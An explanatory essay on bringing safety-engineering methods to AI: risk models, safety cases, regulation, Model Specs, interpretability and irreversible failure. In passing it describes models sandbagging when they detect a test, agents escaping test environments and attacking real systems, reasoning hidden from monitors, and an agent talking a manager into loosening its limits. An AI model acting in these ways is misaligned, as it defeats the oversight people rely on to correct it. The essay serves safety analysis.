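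Multiplying these gives 200 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.02 fatal attacks a year, or one every 50 years. Engineers call this the residual risk. Without the model's safeguards there would be one every five years, which is the inherent risk.

Each percentage has to be estimated as if the earlier steps have already happened. Criminals who can get past the model's safeguards are probably more skilled than most, so they may also be better at breaking into hospitals. If their chances at the next two steps are 60% and 50% instead of 20% and 25%, there will be a fatal attack about every eight years. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent. One reason is that accounting for dependence takes more work, since five parameters have ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters have 45.

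The inputs are also uncertain. Suppose each of the five figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the answer is probably within a factor of about 12 of the truth. If they all push the answer in the same direction, the true figure could be anything from five fatal attacks a year to one in 12,000 years. Analysts usually handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random values for each input and reports the spread of results.

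The calculation covers only the paths that someone has thought of. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, where participants suggested that many current risk models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe.

### How much risk is tolerable?

Whether one fatal attack in 50 years is acceptable depends on what the model is worth to people and who would bear the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question and point out that answers vary widely. People seem to tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains.

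In the UK, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the Health and Safety Executive to set out its reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in almost all cases. Below about 1 in a million, it generally requires no further action. Between these limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that they can stop adding safeguards only when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A named person, the risk owner, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

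Engineers can also use a tolerable level of risk to work out how good a safeguard has to be. If people would accept one fatal attack on a hospital in 5,000 years, and the inherent risk is one in five years, the safeguards may fail only once in 1,000 attempts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces the table that converts such figures into safety integrity levels. That failure rate is the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The invented safeguards above fail one time in ten, which barely qualifies for level 1.

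A probability also needs a clearly defined event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look low-risk if the event is harm from one interaction and high-risk if the event is any harm within a year. For example, if one conversation in a trillion leads to a death, a service with a billion conversations a day has about a 31% chance of causing at least one death in a year.

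### A refinery engineer looks at extinction risk

The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote about hidden failures for MIRI also compared AI with risks that people have accepted elsewhere.

| Activity | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Work at a well-run refinery | About 1 in 10,000 a year | One death |
| A NASA mission with a crew | 1 in 270 per mission | Death of the crew |
| The first atomic bomb | 3 in a million | Setting fire to the atmosphere |
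| Development of advanced AI | 5% to 10% in total | Human extinction |

The refinery figure is the highest yearly risk the industry routinely accepts from a single source, and is close to an average American's chance of dying in a car crash. NASA's figure is its limit for acceptable risk, but the actual failure rate has been nearer 1%. The third figure is the probability above which physicist Arthur Compton had decided to leave the Manhattan Project. The last is the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question.

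The engineer warns against taking the comparison at face value. The AI figure is the total risk from a whole field, while the refinery figure is a yearly risk from one source. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI and the value of future lives. Also, the survey collected opinions about something that has never happened, whereas refineries have decades of accident records.

Even if the experts overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would be 50 to 100 in a million, at least 16 times Compton's limit. Most people also have no say in whether a company trains a more capable model, whereas astronauts know the odds and choose to fly.

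The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a very large investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Together, these would reduce a 5% risk to 50 in a million at best. These are very rough guesses, but the engineer knew of no leading AI company that had published an estimate of the residual risk from its work.

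### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management group, have tried to produce such estimates for cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk much as in the hospital example, by multiplying how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end and how much harm it does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

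For each kind of attack, the researchers estimated the yearly damage without AI, using past incidents and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps that attackers take. To connect AI test scores to real attacks, they asked experts how likely attackers would be to succeed at each step if their AI could solve a particular test problem but nothing harder. They then combined the answers in a simulation.

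Getting these estimates took a lot of work. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

The AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and seemed to lower it in the other two. The simulated experts said that AI tools might slow or mislead skilled attackers, but the researchers also found a statistical cause. The original estimates allowed for a small chance of enormous losses, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges, which lowered the average even if the most likely outcome hardly changed.

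For the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The humans made mistakes too, and one gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models are more useful for showing where experts disagree and which steps of an attack matter most.

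To check the baseline figures, the team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person, and a planted error may be easier to notice than an unintentional one.

### Loss of control has no base rate

SaferAI's researchers hope to apply their method to loss of control as well. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which has a co-author at SaferAI, argues that every stage of the method would fail there. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps like the one MITRE provides for cyberattacks, tests of how models tend to behave are not yet mature enough to supply the probabilities, and no catastrophic cases have occurred so far.

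Even a long record without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety. Ten such years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about 26%. A Bayesian analyst can still calculate an estimate by starting from a prior, an assumption about how likely each possible rate is, but the estimate after ten years would depend almost entirely on that prior. If the analyst starts by treating all rates between 0 and 100% as equally likely, the estimate is about 8% a year. If the analyst starts out fairly sure that the rate is about 1 in 1,000, the estimate stays at about 1 in 1,000. The record also comes mostly from weaker models than the one a company now wants to release.

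*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) therefore gives no combined estimate. It separately assesses the evidence for each property that an AI system would need for loss of control to occur, and describes the evidence overall as making that outcome "weakly plausible". The properties may all be necessary but not sufficient, and no validated model specifies how they combine.

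*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that people can predict the risk before it materialises. It divides the risk into misaligned motive, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and measures 13 aspects of these. Such measurements may well show which of two models is more worrying, but without a catastrophic case to compare them with, nobody can check whether a score means a yearly risk of 1% or one in a million.

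Researchers can, however, begin to estimate how often the early steps happen, because agents have broken out of test environments and attacked real systems. They lack numbers for the later steps, between an agent escaping and people being unable to stop it.

### A safety case that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A safety case consists mainly of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. It does not need a probability for every step. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and several other industries have since adopted it.

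Suppose a company wants to show that its new model cannot give a person without training in chemistry meaningful help in making a nerve agent. Its argument is that making one requires a difficult synthesis, so a model that cannot help with the synthesis cannot give meaningful help. The company then has to support three smaller claims:

- Everyone who wants to make the substance has to carry out the synthesis. Chemists have reviewed the known methods and agree.
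- The model does not enable untrained people to do it. In a trial with a harmless substitute, all 30 volunteers who used the model failed.
- The trial drew out the model's full ability. Staff switched off its refusals, gave it a search tool and checked that the test program recorded answers properly.

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. One defeater here is that an accomplice might do the synthesis, which would undermine the argument even if the test results were correct. Another is that 30 failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 10%. The volunteers may have had a week, while a determined criminal could take a year. The model may also have detected the trial and given less help than it could.

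The company has to answer each defeater or accept it openly as a residual risk. It could run a longer trial with more people, and train a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. If it cannot answer the defeater about an accomplice, it must narrow its claim, for example to say that the model does not help a person working alone. The case also no longer holds once a new version of the model gains the ability, and the company then has to base its argument on its safeguards instead.

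Writing the argument down matters because test results rarely prove a claim by themselves. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published AI example that gives evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the two. The paper sketches its own case about weapons and deceptive models, which covers development, release and later monitoring. But it writes "X%" where a developer would have to supply a result, and it doesn't say what number would be good enough.

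### The Nimrod review and confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for some 30 years. They treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise and left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

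Nancy Leveson made a more general criticism in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation. People who must show that a system is safe tend, through confirmation bias, to look for evidence that it is safe and discount evidence that it is not. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers. In their version of the method, Assurance 2.0, every step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. Reviewers can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the case, and the finished case records the doubts and the answers to them. Engineers can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it.

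Assurance 2.0 also takes into account how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose the company in the example thinks its model is equally likely to have or lack the dangerous ability. A model without the ability would fail the trial 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failed trial raises the company's confidence that the ability is absent from 50% to about 90%. But if a model with the ability would hold back and fail 80% of the time, the same result raises that confidence only to 54%. A reviewer who checks only whether the result fits the claim would miss this difference.

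These rules make bias easier to spot but do not remove its source, because the company usually wants to release the model and still chooses which doubts to record and when an answer is good enough. The Nimrod safety case had outside reviewers, and they did not stop it. Independent reviewers need time, access and the authority to reject a case, and somebody other than the project's managers should choose them.

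### What AI companies publish

Leading AI companies publish three main kinds of safety document. A safety framework states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. A system card describes the tests run on a particular model and their results. In a risk report, the newest of the three, the company assesses the danger from its models and how well its safeguards work.

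*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards. The companies mostly define their limits in words, such as by describing a scenario they want to prevent, and rarely explain why they set a limit where they did. It is also unclear whether the same level means the same risk in different subjects, so a "High" rating for cyberattacks might represent a very different chance of disaster from a "High" rating for biological weapons.

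The frameworks are ahead of the general standards in some ways. Several use low-effort early tests to decide when a model needs a fuller examination, and some provide for outside experts to attack the safeguards. Microsoft assesses risk both before and after adding safeguards, which is close to the distinction between inherent and residual risk.

Standards of practice differ widely between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

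### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report serious incidents. Hazard analysts found no named owner for some of these duties in the companies' public documents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition gives no figure for the probability of such harm.

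The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Code covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign must model and estimate these risks, decide beforehand how much risk they will accept, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts do not agree on which methods qualify.

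| | Limit on risk | Who sets the limit | Official approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | Less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | Regulator | Yes |
| UK nuclear power | Numerical targets, and as low as reasonably practicable | Regulator | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No numerical limit | Developer, in its own framework | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Acceptance criteria, not necessarily numerical | Developer | No |

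The 737 MAX had official approval and passengers still died in crashes, but the regulator could then ground every aircraft until Boeing had changed the design.

Copying the aviation system for general-purpose AI models would be difficult, because the US regulator approves only whole aircraft, engines and propellers. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, it assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft, whereas a general-purpose model does not belong to any one product. Regulators could apply the aviation approach more directly to a finished product, such as a medical assistant for one group of hospitals.

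### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, argues that AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without adopting its thresholds. In their 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They mainly worry about military uses, where officials might approve a dangerous system because its documents contain familiar terms.

One of their examples is the term "safety case". In established practice, society first decides what risk it will accept, and the safety case must then show that the system stays within that limit. Google DeepMind's framework reversed this order by describing the use of a safety case to set a target for how well a model should resist misuse. "Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In computer security, it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders, while AI companies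 use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

Khlaaf and Myers West contrast AI companies with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, or 1 in 10,000, the same as the refinery figure. But he also held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and let others decide which are acceptable, whereas AI companies now do both.

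The companies do not seem to have answered the paper directly, but other researchers' work offers partial replies. Murray and colleagues agree that the frameworks measure abilities instead of risk, and are trying to quantify the risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats the companies' capability levels as a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels, and suggests that industry-wide standards could make the capability levels more precise. Both accept much of the criticism but treat the frameworks as early versions that regulators and engineers can improve.

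Khlaaf and Myers West are right about the thresholds, and neither SB 53 nor the EU Code has filled the gap they identified. They are less convincing when they dismiss tests of dangerous abilities as speculative. They wrote in April 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that had not tested for such abilities would have had less warning of what its agents could do.

A numerical threshold would also be of little use if nobody could check whether a model met it. That would be the case if a company adopted aviation's limit for a general-purpose model, because testing cannot confirm that limit. Regulators could start with limits that outsiders can check, such as the longest time an agent may act without a working monitor. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found general agreement among its 166 expert participants that neither companies nor governments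 should set the thresholds alone.

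## What must be understood about an AI system before these methods can be relied on?

Aviation regulators can require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because engineers can explain, starting from an aircraft's parts, why it should meet that limit. Nobody can give such an explanation for a large language model. Some people who work on AI see this as a reason to adopt engineering practices sooner, while others doubt that those practices can transfer to AI.

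### Achiam and Byrnes

Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam thought people worried about extinction had made an extraordinarily stupid mistake by rejecting those practices. In 2022 Achiam proposed that developers start by having someone "sit down and actually write a damn specification", which would run to hundreds of pages and list specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use.

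Steven Byrnes, one of the people criticized, responded in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI about as capable as a very able person. Byrnes had worked for several years as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

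Those colleagues knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They also had a mathematical model that derived the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its components and predicted that it would work. They used tests to compare measurements with the model's predictions. If a part survived a vibration test but shook twice as much as predicted, they would still have had a problem to solve.

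Byrnes then imagines an AI whose owner wants it to found a company and run it for years, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, the modern cloud computing business didn't exist, so nobody could have specified how to run one. The AI would be valuable because it did things its owner could not have described. It would also work in a world that other AIs were changing, and make decisions too quickly for people to check.

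Byrnes still thinks such an AI needs the old practices. The spacecraft sensor had to work the first time it was used in the real solar atmosphere, and an AI would also have to behave well the first time it had the chance to entrench its own power. Byrnes calls the practices "the bare minimum" for such a task but does not know how to apply them. The specification and tests would presumably have to cover the AI's motives instead of its individual actions.

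Achiam and Byrnes agree that the discipline is necessary. Achiam would start by writing the specification, but Byrnes thinks writing a long list of behaviours is a waste of time until someone understands how to make an AI follow it.

### Three replies from readers

One commenter proposed starting with narrow tasks and making a model succeed at each 99.99% of the time, much as car engineers improve vehicles without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. The car may be extremely reliable there and still fail in cold rain.

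Another commenter would restrict the most powerful AIs to work with limited effects, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check. This is sound engineering, but companies have not restricted their models this way. The long-running OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős was a general-purpose system, and OpenAI paused its internal use after failures that the company's tests had missed.

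Others suggested specifying only the outcomes to avoid. One cited Leveson's methods, under which engineers who must ensure that lightning never strikes a device should keep the device from being outside during a thunderstorm, whatever else it does. Another pointed out that laws already prohibit certain actions.

Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey even "don't break the law". An AI that follows the letter of a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, "Don't do bad things" should work as well as a 300-page list. This objection is strong against prohibitions that the AI has to interpret and obey, but weaker against constraints that separate software enforces, such as a locked account, because these don't depend on how the AI interprets the rule.

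A third reply was that people already know something about building dependable groups from undependable members. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre are well behaved, or all of them are well behaved 99.9% of the time, their operators can use redundancy and something like police work. But how much redundancy helps depends on whether the AIs fail together. If one AI in 1,000 is bad for reasons of its own, a random panel of three will have a bad majority about three times in a million. If all the AIs go wrong in the same 0.1% of situations, the panel fails as often as a single AI, once in 1,000, so voting doesn't help. Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case.

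A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems added that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further gain takes far more money than the last and requires giving up far more features and speed. The commenter expected competitors to overtake any company that accepted these tradeoffs.

### Are behaviour documents specifications?

AI companies now publish something close to what Achiam asked for. In 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. One reader of Byrnes's essay said that such documents already account for a large part of safety work at AI companies, which may be why arguments against specifications sound odd to people there.

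OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two main kinds of rule. Users and developers can change the defaults, such as the model's tone, but cannot override the hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" settles whose instruction the model should follow.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, support for human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases.

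Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as emphasising character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. That makes the constitution closer to Byrnes's idea of a specification about motives, but also harder to check, because a single answer can break a rule but reveals little about character.

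OpenAI now asks its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of their instructions. It argues that a single rule to be helpful and safe would not do as well, because people would have nothing definite to debate and the model would decide where the boundaries lie. This is a good argument for writing the rules down, but it does not show that a model will follow them.

By OpenAI's own account, its models do not yet fully do so, for four reasons:

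- Training may lag behind the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead.
- Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour.
- Training cannot cover every situation that arises in use.
- A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently somewhere new.

Better procedures could largely fix the first. The last is the hardest to detect, because the model's record looks perfect until conditions change.

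### Checking a model against its document

OpenAI measures adherence to its Model Spec with Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios designed to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples each. Newer models score better. OpenAI attributes most of the gain to real improvement and a small part to judging older models by rules written after their release.

A broad test of this kind can reveal which rules a model tends to ignore, but it has too few scenarios per rule to establish a low failure rate for any one of them. A model that passes ten out of ten scenarios for a rule could still break that rule in up to 26% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's account of how it writes the Model Spec also omits error tolerances, which were half of Achiam's proposal. Without a tolerance, a tester cannot tell whether a model's score is good enough to pass.

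OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists two further methods: monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The company has also begun to track the gap between its models' behaviour in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often expressed wrong ideas about a test's purpose. In November 2026 the research group Transluce announced that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI assessing the company's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). This is a form of independent verification, but it covers the tests and not the models directly.

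An altimeter can show whether an autopilot stayed within 100 feet of its target altitude, and the autopilot does not have to understand the requirement. Some parts of the Model Spec can be checked in a similar way. For instance, a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task, and an activity log may show whether it did.

Other parts require judgement from both the model and the tester. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model should consider whether the user might regret it, but leave the decision to the user. Readers may disagree about whether a warning is considerate or patronising. OpenAI's standard for a good rule is that two readers should usually agree on whether an answer complies, and testers could measure how often they do. If careful readers disagree about 10% of answers, a reported violation rate of 1% means very little for that rule.

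One rule in the October version is meant to make tests more informative. Models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like an evaluation. If a model followed this rule perfectly, its ability to recognise a test would matter less. But testers cannot assume that it follows the rule, because whether it does is one of the things they need to find out.

Even if a model followed its specification perfectly, developers would still need to validate the specification by checking that it requires the right things. OpenAI removed passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity from its Model Spec and described them as style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks they were much more than that. Testing the model cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the Model Spec should require.

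### What interpretability can support

Byrnes also wants a model of the system that predicts its behaviour. For a neural network, this would have to come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside the network. The most ambitious version aims to read a network as a programmer reads code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this is hard. A single neuron often contributes to several unrelated features. Even when researchers separate the features, the network can contain strong connections between features that are never active together, so a map of the connections can be misleading.

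Turner and colleagues studied these connections in a one-layer language model, where they could trace how the connections combine to produce behaviour. The largest models have many layers and many more connections.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained that a Google DeepMind team would no longer pursue this goal and would work on problems where it could measure progress on current models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the Anthropic team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months.

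Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One learns to turn the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the internal state.

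Nothing in this training directly rewards a description for being true or easy to understand, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that lets one of them rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Automated auditors with the tool were also better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

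Such a tool can contribute to a safety case as an imperfect medical test contributes to a diagnosis. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is concealing a harmful plan, and the tool would reveal 80% of such plans without raising false alarms. A clean result would lower the chance to about 2%. That is useful evidence, but it falls far short of aviation's targets, and the 80% figure would have to be estimated from planted cases, which may be easier to find than real ones.

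Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are nonetheless becoming more necessary. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's.

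*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts from the principle that every safety technique fails under some conditions. Some interpretability methods, for example, may fail if a dangerous behaviour has no stable counterpart inside the model. These methods are therefore most valuable alongside others that fail for different reasons.

Cammarata is more hopeful, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled networks. In the last layer of one well-known image classifier, almost no neurons made sense on their own. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of adjustable values.

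If Cammarata is right, the missing explanation may be much closer than Lindsey's and Nanda's decisions suggest. Engineers would still have to predict the system's behaviour from what its neurons do. Knowing what every transistor in a computer does is not enough to predict whether its software will crash, and Byrnes's colleagues needed a model that connected the parts to the performance of the whole.

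### Failures that nobody can undo

Most engineering fields gained their understanding partly through failure. Suppose a company releases 20 systems in turn, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure. It should expect about one, after which it can repair the system and improve the next. But if a serious failure is irreversible, the company can't apply what it learned, and it has only a 36% chance of releasing all 20 without one.

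Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers plan for recovery as well as prevention. A system that develops an error should return to normal or shut down with as little loss as possible, and people should have a plan for recovering from any loss that does occur. Some ordinary losses can't be recovered from; for example, nobody can make leaked information secret again. If an AI could prevent people from correcting it, they would be unable to recover from any kind of failure.

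*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* applies this to the companies' hope that AI will help align stronger AI. Nobody knows how hard that problem is, and the methods are untried. The early builders of steam engines could learn from engines that failed, but a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI system may leave no chance to try again.

Byrnes argues that, however gradually AI improves, AIs will at some stage have opportunities that no safe test could offer them. The usual reply is that gradual progress lets developers find problems while they are still small. Byrnes compares the situation to the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the power, and then one with a fifth, would not have made the full-sized bomb safe to try, so the physicists had to rely on calculation.

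The analogy fits a danger that gives no warning below some threshold, but many problems with AI agents have had warning signs. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary system for disclosing such problems and included six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Trial and error worked when OpenAI turned failures of its long-running agents into new tests.

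That was possible because staff could still see what the agents had done and switch them off. Gradual progress is therefore a good reply to concerns about failures that leave those abilities intact, but a poor one for failures that remove them. If an agent has never had the chance to disable its oversight, its past behavior is little evidence of what it would do with that chance. A company can postpone this problem by withholding the chance, which requires controlling the agent's access but doesn't require a theory of its motives.

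### Which methods work without seeing inside?

Byrnes treats the practices as a package, but they do not all depend on the same knowledge.

| Method or claim | What engineers need to know |
|---|---|
| Failure rate of one version in tested conditions | The mix of inputs in use, and that the model behaves the same way in tests |
| Hazard analysis with STPA | What the model can affect, and who can observe and correct it |
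| A guard or a limit on permissions | Which actions are dangerous, and every route by which the model could take them |
| How often several models fail together | Why each one fails, or enough shared failures to count |
| Behaviour in conditions that nobody can test | How the model reaches its decisions |
| That a model is not hiding an ability or a plan | How the model reaches its decisions, or a proven way to detect concealment |

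Companies can use the first three now, within their limits. Byrnes's objection applies most strongly to the last two. Bloomfield and Rushby write that random tests and simulated attacks provide very low confidence for critical uses, and that testers lack theories for getting "from something measured to something useful".

One proposed answer is to build a better-understood system around the model. Engineers define a "viability domain", a region of operation in which the whole system stays safe, and add simple protection to keep the system inside it. Nuclear reactor operators, for example, watch a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow, rather than every event in the core.

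One of Byrnes's commenters similarly proposed limiting the computing power and electricity that an AI model can use, and building an isolated switch that cuts power to its data centre. Engineers could make such a switch extremely reliable without understanding the model, but someone would still have to know when to use it.

Reactor operators know which temperature is dangerous because physicists understand what heat does to the core. An AI company can likewise choose sensible limits on an agent's spending, the data it sends out and the accounts it can open, because people understand the harm each could do. But the company has no comparable measurement for an agent gradually persuading a manager to relax those limits, and its measurements of spending, data and accounts could all stay normal while this happened.
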